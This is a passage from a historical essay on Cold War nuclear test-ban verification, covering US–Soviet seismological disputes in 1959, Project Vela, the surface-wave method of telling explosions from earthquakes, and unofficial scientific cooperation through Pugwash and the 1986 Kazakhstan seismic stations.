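### New data and two formulas

In October 1958 the United States exploded several more bombs underground, in a series called Hardtack II. Barth counts five that produced significant seismic waves. According to Richards and Zavales, only Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons by their figure, 22 by Barth's) produced data good enough to judge the proposed network. American seismologists concluded that small tests would be harder to identify than the experts had thought. In January 1959 the chief US negotiator told Tsarapkin that the Geneva network would identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons, instead of 5.

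The Soviets refused for months to consider the new data. They finally sent their seismologists to Technical Working Group 2, which met in Geneva in November and December 1959. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding because the case for a treaty rested on it, and he dismissed the American findings as "views". The American scientists had instructions to update the old estimates in light of the new tests.

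Much of the argument was about how large a tremor an explosion of a given yield produces. Carl Romney, a Defense Department seismologist, fitted the data with M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is seismic magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons. The Soviet seismologists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes, and proposed M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y.

| Yield | Magnitude, American formula | Magnitude, Soviet formula | Difference |
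|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kt | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kt | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |
| 45 kt | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0.00 |

The formulas give the same result when (1/3) log Y = 0.55, so log Y = 1.65 and Y is about 45 kilotons. The two sides therefore largely agreed about big explosions but disagreed about small ones, the kind a cheater would be most likely to try.

The difference of 0.55 matters because small earthquakes are so common. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become ten times as frequent with each whole step down in magnitude, so a drop of 0.55 means about 3.5 times as many. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000. The Soviets first put it at 7,400, lower than the American figure by roughly the expected factor of 3.5.

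In their final report the Soviets lowered their figure to 3,000, which the formulas alone cannot explain. This may be partly because the delegations also disagreed about how to measure magnitude. Charles Richter had defined his scale only for local earthquakes. Seismologists had extended it to distant ones in different ways, which produced three scales that did not quite match. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, suggested that someone who wanted low readings for explosions would choose the scale the Americans had chosen. Romney called this "an incredibly complicated distortion of the magnitude scales".

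Both formulas were wrong. Richards and Zavales cite measurements from 1981 that give a magnitude of 3.92 for 1 kiloton in Nevada, almost exactly halfway between the two formulas' values. By 1960 Romney himself was apparently using M = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, which has the same slope as the Soviet formula. At the site where the Soviet Union later held most of its underground tests, 1 kiloton produces a magnitude of about 4.45, higher than even the Soviets claimed. The Soviet formula would have been more accurate there, but the Soviets could not have known this in 1959 because they had not yet tested a nuclear weapon underground.

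### The seismograph and the missing stations

The Soviets also attacked the instrument that produced the new data, a seismograph designed by Hugo Benioff of the California Institute of Technology. They said it distorted signals and did not match the design the experts had agreed on in 1958. Fisk replied that no existing instrument matched that design, including the Soviet ones. When the Americans argued that the Benioff met the specifications if they were read properly, Fedorov said that people could interpret the Bible in many ways but that the 1958 report was clear. The objection was legalistic, because even if the Benioff differed from the agreed design, the Soviets still had to show that the difference changed the result.

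They had a better case about which readings to count. Seismic waves lose much of their strength between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, because a layer deep in the Earth bends them away from the surface. Stations in this "shadow zone" record weak signals, so including them lowers the average magnitude. Riznichenko left out all readings from 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres, along with two Californian stations with unusually low readings. For Blanca, he got an average of 5.1, while the Americans, who kept all the readings, got 4.8.

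The mathematician John Tukey, a member of the American team, told Riznichenko that almost any other statistician would find his method very peculiar. Romney insisted that his side had used all the data, "and used properly". Yet a simple average of readings from inside and outside the shadow zone depends on where the stations are. The usual remedy is to correct the weak readings for distance. Riznichenko said that the problem needed further analysis and that, until it was done, he could only leave those points out. The Soviet decision to drop the smaller explosions from the formula is harder to defend, since small explosions were the main subject of the dispute.

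The Americans had also doubted some high readings. They lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06 after deciding that the seven best stations near the test had given unusually large results. Both estimates had a margin of error of 0.4, about twice the size of the correction.

### The big hole

The most serious challenge to a ban came from a theory called decoupling. In 1958, at Teller's suggestion, physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, looked for ways to hide an underground test. In an ordinary test, the bomb is packed tightly in rock, which the blast crushes and pushes permanently outward. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls, which flex and spring back. Albert Latter and his colleagues at RAND calculated that such a cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up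 to 300.

By the American formula, a 300-kiloton explosion, about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, should produce a magnitude of 6.1. Magnitude is the logarithm of the signal's strength, so a 300-fold reduction in the signal lowers it by log 300, or about 2.5, to 3.65. That is the same magnitude as an ordinary 1-kiloton test, which the Geneva network could seldom identify.

Latter opposed a test ban and Hans Bethe, a leading American physicist, campaigned for one, but in Geneva both defended the theory that a big hole would muffle a bomb. They could do so because the theory concerned the behaviour of rock, while they disagreed about the risks worth taking for a treaty. Bethe still argued for a ban in his 1960 article *The Case for Ending Atomic Testing*, where he recalled that the Soviets seemed stunned by the idea, which implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating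 on a massive scale.

Fedorov at first refused to discuss Latter's theory. Konstantin Goubkin then argued that a cavity would have essentially no effect on the signal, and Mikhail Sadovsky said a cavity might even strengthen it. The British reported results from small TNT explosions in cavities, which seemed to support the theory. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviets eventually admitted the theory was valid but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. Barth, however, writes that they rejected it as speculation to the end. Fedorov also attacked Latter personally, because Latter had written a book with Teller that opposed a ban. He asked Fisk whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent that.

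The practical objection was a good one, since a cheater would have to dig an enormous cavity in secret. In March 1959 an American panel under Lloyd Berkner had also estimated that decoupling would probably reduce the apparent yield only about tenfold. Later explosions in cavities showed a reduction by a factor of less than 300, but they confirmed the effect and so disproved the claim that a cavity would have none.

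The talks ended without joint conclusions on the disputed points, and each delegation attached its own statement to the report. Barth found that on these points every scientist's position matched his nationality. He also found no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told the Americans to disagree. Bethe's conduct supports the finding about the Americans, because he defended a theory that damaged the treaty he wanted. No Soviet scientist is on record as doing the same, but it would have been riskier for a Soviet scientist than it was for Bethe.

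### Three, six, seven or twenty inspections

In February 1960 the Americans proposed the threshold treaty described earlier, with about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. This was 30 per cent of the events they expected to remain unidentified. They chose that percentage by judging how great a risk of exposure would deter a cheater. The Soviet Union had insisted in 1959 that political considerations should determine the number, and by 1961 it was offering three.

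When seismologists found in 1962 that the Soviet Union had far fewer earthquakes than they had assumed, Kennedy's advisers had to decide how many inspections to give up. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001) includes a transcript of their meeting on 1 August. The official demand was still 12 to 20 inspections. Kennedy said he understood that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had looked at the new findings and concluded that six would be enough. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reported that Senator Richard Russell would probably accept fewer inspections on scientific grounds, but would still fight any treaty that gave up international supervision of the stations on Soviet soil.

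McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked what would happen if scientific advances made inspections unnecessary for detecting tests. He added that some people wanted inspections mainly to establish a principle. John McCloy, who had advised Kennedy on disarmament, denied that this was his reason and said that he needed to know whether the Soviets were cheating. He also said that the United States should not yield on inspection now because it would matter in all later disarmament talks.

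That autumn, a misunderstanding made the bargaining worse. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets apparently thought afterwards that Washington would accept two to four inspections. According to the State Department, Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas with few earthquakes. In December Khrushchev announced that he accepted Dean's "offer". Kennedy had to tell him that no such offer existed, which meant that Khrushchev had publicly made a concession and received nothing for it.

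The Americans later came down to seven inspections. In their letter of April 1963, in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Kennedy and Macmillan attributed the remaining gap to "two different lines of reasoning". The Americans had started from a count of unexplained tremors, while Khrushchev based his number on how much foreign inspection he would tolerate, since he regarded more than three inspections as spying.

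### Who decides what is adequate?

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) that experts cannot settle such a dispute because judging whether a rival complies is itself a political problem. On her account, states that distrust each other have to balance the danger of cheating against the danger of spying, which would be difficult even if everyone wanted an agreement. People who do not want one can exploit the difficulty by demanding more certainty than any system could provide. Gallagher argues that governments agree on verification when the important players want a treaty and believe they can bear the burdens of checking it.

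The American debate of August 1962 fits her argument well. McNamara reportedly thought six inspections sufficient while official policy required at least twice as many, although both positions rested on the same seismic data. Drawing on Gallagher, Daley (2026) says in *Proving the Negative* that neither the Soviet figure of three inspections nor the American figure of seven came from a technical expert, and that each expressed a political judgement about acceptable doubt. This is true of the Soviet figure but only partly true of the American one, because the revised earthquake count constrained the American demand even if it did not determine the exact number.

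The technical doubts also had a real basis. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device called Gnome about 350 metres under New Mexico. Seismologists who calculated its position from distant records put it some 130 kilometres deep. Under rules the Soviets had proposed in 1960, any event deeper than 60 kilometres would have counted as an earthquake and been exempt from inspection. The error in the calculated map location would also have put the real site outside the area inspectors could search. A government relying on those rules would have missed a nuclear explosion that nobody had tried to hide.

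But American officials did overestimate the problem. In 1959 Romney told Congress that, each year, 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, after a decade of research, seismologists put the number at about zero. The mistake helped opponents of a ban, but this does not show that anyone made it on purpose. Romney had records from very few explosions, and an analyst advising a government on its security has good reason to assume the worst.

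Gallagher's argument therefore holds for the choice of a standard, but it explains less about why the scientists disagreed in 1959. With so few explosions to study, honest seismologists could reach different answers, and their governments' wishes probably influenced which answers they found convincing. More data could narrow that disagreement but could do little about Khrushchev's objection. He feared what inspectors would see on Soviet territory, and better seismographs would not have made their visits less intrusive.

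At the final talks in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and said he would allow none, though no new seismic finding had prompted the change. The American delegation had brought one seismologist, Frank Press, to Moscow and tried to arrange for him to meet Soviet seismologists. Their hosts replied that all of them were out of town or otherwise unavailable.

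## Project Vela and the growth of seismology

By the time of the Moscow talks in July 1963, the United States had spent almost four years paying scientists to make secret tests easier to recognise. The programme, Project Vela, began with a panel under Lloyd Berkner. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, set up the panel to get advice because the new data from Nevada and the theory of the big hole were threatening the Geneva negotiations.

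### What the Berkner panel asked for

The panel, which reported on 16 March 1959, had to assess a tiny field. According to Richards and Zavales, only a few tens of institutions practised seismology, and outsiders rarely saw their paper records. No instrument could record both weak and strong signals. Pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national funding.

The panel first sought to rescue the Geneva network. It proposed raising the number of seismometers at each station from 10 to 100, so that analysts could read the first motion of the ground more easily. Adding recordings together strengthens a signal that reaches every instrument and partly cancels random noise. If the noise at each seismometer is independent, the ratio of signal to noise grows with the square root of the number of instruments. Ten times as many seismometers would therefore improve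 the ratio by a factor of about 3.2, or half a magnitude unit. The panel also wanted unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, and expected them to identify 98 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton.

For the longer term, it recommended basic research, instruments in deep boreholes, computer analysis of waveforms, and modern equipment for 100 to 200 existing stations around the world. It estimated the cost at about $18 million a year, plus $12 million a year for two years for underground chemical and nuclear explosions.

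The panel got the increase in research money it had asked for. The Defense Department started the programme on 2 September 1959 and funded it through the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon office founded the year before in response to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. ARPA had a headquarters staff of about 70 and relied on the armed services and other agencies to manage its contracts. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the programme spent $202 million on seismology before 1970, an average of about $20 million a year and nearly thirty times the earlier level. In 1970 it spent $31 million, more than forty times the earlier level. These multiples ignore inflation, and they also overstate the growth of research because much of the early money went into installing and running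 instruments.

### Watching space

Vela had three parts. Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions, Vela Hotel put detectors on satellites, and Vela Sierra used instruments on the ground to look for explosions at high altitude.

A separate panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky had studied how to detect tests above the atmosphere. Notes on an Air Force plan, in a document collection hosted by ICAAD, give the panel's range as 50 kilometres from the Earth to 300 million kilometres, twice the distance to the sun. In December 1960 the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA agreed to build the satellites together, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems*. The satellites carried detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, which a nuclear explosion releases in large amounts and which travel freely where there is no air to absorb them.

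The first pair of Vela satellites reached orbit in October 1963, six days after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect. *VELA*, an article on the satellites, reports that twelve were launched and that they had recorded about 40 events by 1984. They also measured the natural radiation in space, which Van Atta, in a history of the agency, lists among their achievements. Analysts needed those measurements to tell a distant bomb from a burst of natural radiation.

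The Senate approved the treaty before any Vela satellite was in orbit, even though a Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze had judged in 1962 that tests in space would be difficult to detect. Tony Tether, who later directed the agency, told Defense Media Network that the United States signed the treaty only because of Vela Hotel. The dates make that claim hard to accept as it stands, though the prospect of the satellites may have reassured some senators.

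### Standard instruments

Under Vela Uniform, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey built the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which every earthquake seismologist could use. The network grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. The stations recorded continuously on photographic paper in a single format.

Standard instruments removed one cause of the disputes in Geneva. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the Blanca and Logan tests had been calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, so each delegation could question the other's readings. When two stations use matched, calibrated seismographs, differences between their records come from the ground and the path of the waves.

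The network soon detected Soviet tests. On 11 October 1961 the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test, in East Kazakhstan. Six of the new stations and one in Sweden recorded the explosion, which had a magnitude of about 4.8. Hardly anyone in the test ban debate seems to have known about it. When the Atomic Energy Commission announced another Soviet underground test the following February, supporters of a ban welcomed the quick identification of what was widely believed to be the first.

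Vela also contributed to the revised count of Soviet earthquakes that Kennedy's advisers discussed in August 1962. Seismologists had extrapolated the old figures from earthquake records of 1932 and 1936. With newer data, their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 fell from 600 a year to 170. This was probably the most useful early result for the negotiators.

Other money went into arrays of seismometers. ARPA's planners chose to build seven small arrays in the United States, similar to those agreed in Geneva. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, seemed able to detect events of magnitude 4 more than 3,000 kilometres away, but to identify events reliably only when they approached the equivalent of 5 kilotons. Researchers found that placing seismometers in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio five to ten times. In 1965 the much bigger Large Aperture Seismic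 Array began operating in Montana.

### Explosions made for research

Earthquakes cost nothing but come without labels. An explosion of known size, place and time lets seismologists check their methods against the right answer.

The first results showed that the strength of a seismic signal depended heavily on the rock around the explosion. The Gnome explosion, in New Mexico salt, produced significantly larger signals than Logan, a bigger explosion in tuff, the volcanic rock of earlier American tests. Seismologists had expected an explosion in salt to produce a weaker signal than the same explosion in tuff. Gnome was the first clear sign to the Americans that no single formula relating magnitude to yield would work everywhere. They also found that a test in alluvium, a loose sediment, gave a signal only a seventh as large as one in tuff. A country violating a test ban could exploit this by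 testing in alluvium, although the ground above would probably collapse and leave a visible hole.

Decoupling was harder to test. In early 1960, researchers on Project Cowboy set off chemical explosions in cavities. The results broadly supported Albert Latter's theory but suggested a smaller effect than his factor of 300. John DeNoyer, a Vela manager who favoured a test ban, then pushed for a full experiment, according to the American Institute of Physics. The plan, Project Dribble, called for six explosions. In 1962 its managers expected that digging a cavity for a 100-ton explosion would take a year and cost $3.2 million. They spent more than that without starting to dig. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign of how difficult evasion would be, even without the need for secrecy.

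The Salmon nuclear explosion of October 1964, with a yield of 5.3 kilotons, created a cavity in a salt dome in Mississippi. In December 1966 a second nuclear device, Sterling, exploded inside that cavity with a yield of 0.38 kilotons. Its seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than the signal a bomb of the same yield would have produced if packed tightly in salt.

A factor of 70, which lowers the magnitude by about 1.8, lies between the Berkner panel's estimate of 10 and Latter's estimate of 300. It is also well below the 200 that Carl Romney had given Congress in March 1963. Soviet experts had objected in Geneva that nobody had shown decoupling would work in practice. Sterling showed that it did work, but less well than the Americans most worried about it had claimed.

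The experiment did not fully settle whether a violator could hide a larger test in practice. At a given depth, the volume of the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield, so muffling a 5-kiloton explosion as well as Sterling was muffled would take about 13 times the space. A violator could not make the cavity with a bomb, because seismologists would detect that explosion. Studies done alongside Cowboy concluded that engineers could dissolve large cavities in salt with water, but that method is slow, and a government would have to dispose of the brine without drawing attention.

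### The method that worked

Seismologists soon realised that first motion, the method on which the experts of 1958 had based their network, was very unreliable. A weak P-wave often rises gradually out of the background noise, so the analyst cannot tell whether the trace first went up or down. Adding seismometers reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Several seismologists found the answer in the early 1960s, when they noticed that underground explosions produce unusually weak surface waves. These waves spread along the Earth's surface, like ripples on a pond, whereas P-waves are body waves, which pass through the deep interior. Surface waves also oscillate much more slowly, typically once every 20 seconds, while a P-wave recorded far away oscillates between once every two seconds and five times a second.

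An explosion and an earthquake can send out P-waves of the same strength but surface waves of very different strengths. An explosion gives a small volume of rock a short push, roughly equal in all directions. In an earthquake, two sides of a fault slide past each other, often along kilometres of its length and for a longer time. This larger, slower sideways movement is much better at generating long surface waves.

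To use the method, an analyst takes four steps:

1. Locate the event and estimate its depth. A deep event, or one well out to sea, needs no further test.
2. Measure the P-wave at many distant stations and calculate the body-wave magnitude, written *mb*.
3. Measure the surface waves and calculate the surface-wave magnitude, *Ms*.
4. Compare the two with known earthquakes and explosions. An event with a low *Ms* for its *mb* is probably an explosion.

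James Brune and two colleagues at Columbia University's Lamont observatory compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Among events with equally strong short-period waves, most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from any explosion. Another group found an *Ms* of only 3.9 for an American explosion in the Aleutian Islands, where an earthquake with the same *mb* should have given about 6.1. Because the scale is logarithmic, the earthquake's surface waves would have been about 160 times as large. A 1971 study of explosions and earthquakes in Nevada found an average gap of 0.8 units, or a factor of about six. The gap evidently varies from place to place, but the Nevada explosions and earthquakes could still be distinguished even below magnitude 4.

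The method does not always work, because surface waves from a small event can disappear in the noise, leaving nothing to compare, and deep earthquakes also produce weak surface waves. Lynn Sykes and two colleagues later combined it with simpler checks. They could dismiss 90 per cent of all events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes because of their depth or their position at sea, and comparing *Ms* with *mb* identified all the rest.

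Brune's results appeared on 1 June 1963, six weeks before the talks opened in Moscow. They were too late to change anyone's position.

### Good enough for a ban?

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had achieved the level of monitoring that the US government had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. They add that the network would have worked down to about magnitude 3, ten times better than the required magnitude 4.

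Their own evidence supports a somewhat narrower claim. The standard network allowed routine identification down to magnitude 4.5. With more stations to cover Europe and Asia, it would have been enough for the treaty proposed in 1960, which covered underground tests above 4.75. But Washington dropped that threshold in 1962, and in 1963 its officials were worrying about events down to 4.0. The best evidence the two authors cite for events below 4.5 comes only from Nevada.

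The geology of the main Soviet test site strengthens their case, because it made tests there much easier to detect than Americans believed. By the later formula for the site, magnitude 4.5 corresponds to about 1.2 kilotons, compared with about 5 kilotons in Nevada. The 1960 threshold would have stopped ordinary Soviet tests there above about 2.5 kilotons, not 20. But the firm measurements came only decades later, so an adviser in 1968 could not have relied on them.

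In 1962 McGeorge Bundy asked what would happen if science made inspections unnecessary. By the end of the 1960s it had gone a long way towards doing so for tests of more than a few kilotons, but no comprehensive ban followed. Governments took up a ban again briefly in the late 1970s and agreed a text only in 1996. In the three decades after the talks of the early 1960s failed, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

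One reason is the bargain that got the 1963 treaty through the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on four conditions, and Kennedy accepted them. The United States had to improve its ability to detect violations, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and run an extensive programme of underground tests. The same deal therefore included both verification research and the tests that a full ban would end. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later called this a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament.

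The continued tests also supplied much of the data that improved monitoring. Seismologists had one contained explosion to study in 1958 and hundreds a decade or two later. Monitoring matured because negotiators in 1963 had left underground tests legal, so it would be unfair to say they simply ignored a solved problem.

Technical doubts also persisted. Someone who accepted that monitoring worked at 5 kilotons could still ask whether it worked at 1 kiloton, or at 5 kilotons in a salt cavity. Some of these questions were serious. But according to *The politics of verification*, a study from a seismology consortium and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned against testing, people misused technical arguments in the American-Soviet verification talks from 1982 to 1990 to keep tests going. The writers had a side in that dispute, but the history of the 1960s makes the charge credible.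 Research can lower the yield at which a cheater escapes notice, but it cannot make a government want to stop testing.

### What military money did to the field

The Pentagon funded Vela to find out what the Soviet Union was exploding, which it would have wanted to know with or without a treaty. Much of the research it needed was also basic science. Distant stations had misplaced the Gnome test because seismic waves travel at different speeds through the crust in different regions, so locating a secret test required mapping the crust. The American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Louis Charles Pakiser, 1998 June 15* (1998) records that the US Geological Survey's crustal studies contributed to Vela.

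The largest scientific benefit came from the standard network. Its earthquake records helped to establish plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates. With uniform instruments, seismologists could locate earthquakes precisely enough to trace the edges of the plates. They could also use the direction of first motion, which had been a poor guide to small explosions, to work out which way the faults beneath the oceans were slipping. In the late 1990s Kai-Henrik Barth, the historian of the Geneva talks, interviewed several of the people involved, including Bryan Isacks of the Lamont observatory, who took part in the tectonic revolution. According to the catalogue of the American Institute of Physics (1998), Isacks reflects in his interview on Vela's influence on his career and on seismology as a whole.

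Project Vela had a mixed effect on openness. Seismologists who had once guarded their own paper records could now get copies of records from a worldwide network. But the 1971 results from Nevada, which bore directly on whether a test ban could be verified, were not released for several years. Public debate about verification went on without some of the best evidence.

Military interests also influenced the design of experiments. In 1960 the Defense Department planned to add studies of weapons effects to nuclear explosions that were supposedly for seismology. Soviet negotiators had demanded safeguards against weapons work in such tests, and on this point their suspicion was justified. Washington postponed the explosions indefinitely because the two sides could not agree on safeguards.

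It is harder to judge whether the money bought opinions. Barth found that scientists in Geneva had divided by nationality, but those inside Vela held differing views. Romney, whose pessimistic estimates had helped the opponents of a ban, became a leading figure in Vela's detection systems, while DeNoyer managed part of the programme and wanted a ban. Vela's money did not silence Sykes, who helped improve the monitoring of Soviet explosions and later argued before Congress that seismology was good enough to verify a ban. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, he recalls resistance from "exceedingly conservative people", particularly in the agency that had run Vela.

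Dependence on one funder made the field's income unstable. ARPA's seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979 and was back at $18 million by 1982. Universities were less affected because they received roughly $6 million a year until 1983, which was about a fifth of the budget in 1970 and three-quarters of it in 1979. Later the agency moved its money into computer systems. In 1990 Congress took some of that money to create a university programme under the Air Force, but the programme's funding was so uncertain that many leading seismologists stayed out.

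Support for basic research fell again just after governments had agreed on a comprehensive ban. The National Research Council said the funding planned for outside researchers in 1997 was a major decrease, although these researchers now had to study not only seismic waves but also radioactive particles and sound waves in the sea and air. By then the Energy Department was taking over much of the work. Its research budget for the test ban that year was $69.6 million, of which $45.1 million went to satellites and $11.6 million to seismology. On-site inspection, one of Vela's original research goals and the main obstacle to a comprehensive ban in 1963, received $0.2 million.

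## Unofficial cooperation between US and Soviet scientists

After a quarter-century of research under Vela and its successors, seismologists had far better instruments, but Americans needed Moscow's permission to run them near the main Soviet test site. In 1986 a private environmental group from New York got that permission through an unofficial channel of the kind that American and Soviet scientists had kept open since the 1950s. Scientists working through such channels could not sign treaties, so they affected policy only when they brought home something useful, such as an argument, a plan or a measurement, and found an official who would listen.

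### The manifesto and the Pugwash Conferences

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell released the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed a few days before his death that April. The other signers included Linus Pauling and Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime bomb project. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end human life, and they called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. They wrote that they were speaking as human beings, not as members of any nation.

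In 1957, scientists from both blocs held the first of the Pugwash Conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where they met. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes this first meeting as a rare channel between East and West. The conferences later became a forum for discussing nuclear agreements outside the official talks.

Pugwash participants were supposed to attend as individuals, but governments were still involved. According to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the American delegates at times kept in close touch with the White House because foreign colleagues took them more seriously if they had access to power. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade some government advisers to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. The Chinese government controlled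 its delegation outright. Critics in the United States called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hardliners thought it served Western imperialism.

Missile defence is the best-known case in which the talks may have changed minds. In the 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles to shoot down incoming warheads. American scientists argued that such defences would make the arms race worse, because a country that feared its missiles would be intercepted would build more. Their Soviet colleagues did not accept this at first. The Americans kept making this argument at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of it in 1964. Gronlund attributes the Soviet scientists' change of mind partly to that group and partly to a 1968 article by Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, which described many ways to defeat a missile defence. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic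 Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited these systems.

The same year, Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, reported on Pugwash's first 15 years to the leaders of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists six agreements that Millionshchikov traced to Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty, the 1963 test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention. His report shows that a well-placed Soviet scientist was willing to credit Pugwash with these agreements in private. But he wrote it to justify continued government support, so he had a reason to make the list long.

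### A new channel in the 1980s

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, which reopened the argument about missile defence. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, had helped review similar Soviet proposals and knew their weaknesses. He organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, which wrote to ask American scientists whether they still opposed such defences. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened, and the two groups began visiting each other.

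*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is an account by three of the participants. Frank von Hippel chaired the American federation, and Roald Sagdeev was Velikhov's deputy and later his successor. Sagdeev led studies that advised the Soviet government not to copy the American programme and to rely on cheaper countermeasures.

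The Americans also explained their own politics to the Soviet physicists, who could hardly have worked out the views of Congress and the public from technical journals. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, heard his hosts say that disarmament was impossible while the American programme went ahead. He argued instead that if both sides began to cut their missiles, the programme would lose its political support in the United States.

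Velikhov could pass such advice on to Mikhail Gorbachev. He had accompanied Gorbachev on a trip to Britain in December 1984, and he became a close adviser after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban.

### Three stations in Kazakhstan

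That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, funded by private donors. Von Hippel offered to look for Western partners. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), was working on a similar idea, which he presented at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. He suggested that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around each country's main test site. Velikhov spent a weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval, and on 28 May he signed an agreement with Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman.

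The formal decision took six more weeks. The Soviet Communist Party (CPSU) Central Committee's resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) is dated 9 July, the day the American team reached Kazakhstan with its equipment. It followed a memo from six senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers. The leadership put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and ordered the party's propaganda department to publicise the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations.

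The stations were at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, on granite hills around the Semipalatinsk test site. The team began with portable instruments on the surface. Soviet workers then drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise, and finished the sites in early November 1986. The NRDC planned to install the permanent instruments in January 1987, so the project used the portable ones until at least the end of 1986.

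The permanent instruments were designed to record ground motion at frequencies up to 100 hertz, far above the range that seismologists normally use for distant earthquakes. High frequencies help separate a small explosion from an earthquake that happens at about the same time. A Norwegian array recorded such a pair in September 1979. The record shows a distant earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a half-kiloton Soviet test stands out as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. But high-frequency waves fade quickly in some kinds of rock, and Western seismologists had never been able to measure how well they travelled around Semipalatinsk.

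*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reported an early result from the Karkaralinsk station, which recorded a magnitude 4.6 earthquake 626 kilometres away on 21 July 1986. The P-wave was still above the noise at 30 hertz, the highest frequency the temporary equipment could usefully record. A single earthquake is limited evidence, but it supported the view that the rock under eastern Kazakhstan carries seismic waves unusually well. The two teams later set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure this more carefully.

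The project depended on private money, most of it from American foundations. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the first year's cost at $2.4 million. The NRDC hoped to hand the project over to the US government. Some officials quietly helped, and DeWind's contacts sped up the export permits, but Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project in public.

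The American half of the exchange went more slowly. The NRDC chose sites in Nevada and California, but the Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit them only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the measurement method it preferred. The Soviets replied that these seismologists were the wrong people to judge CORRTEX. The seismologists reached Nevada about two years after the Americans had arrived in Kazakhstan.

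### What the stations could not record

The Soviet Union required the Americans to turn off their instruments if it resumed testing, which greatly limited what they could learn. In February 1987, after the United States had carried out another test, Soviet officials told the team at Karkaralinsk to shut down for at least three days. Cochran had asked Gorbachev himself for permission to keep recording but was refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. Soviet officials gave the same order before each of the next Soviet tests that year. The shutdowns at least gave advance notice of tests. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon*, Jacob Scherr of the NRDC used one to predict a test within days.

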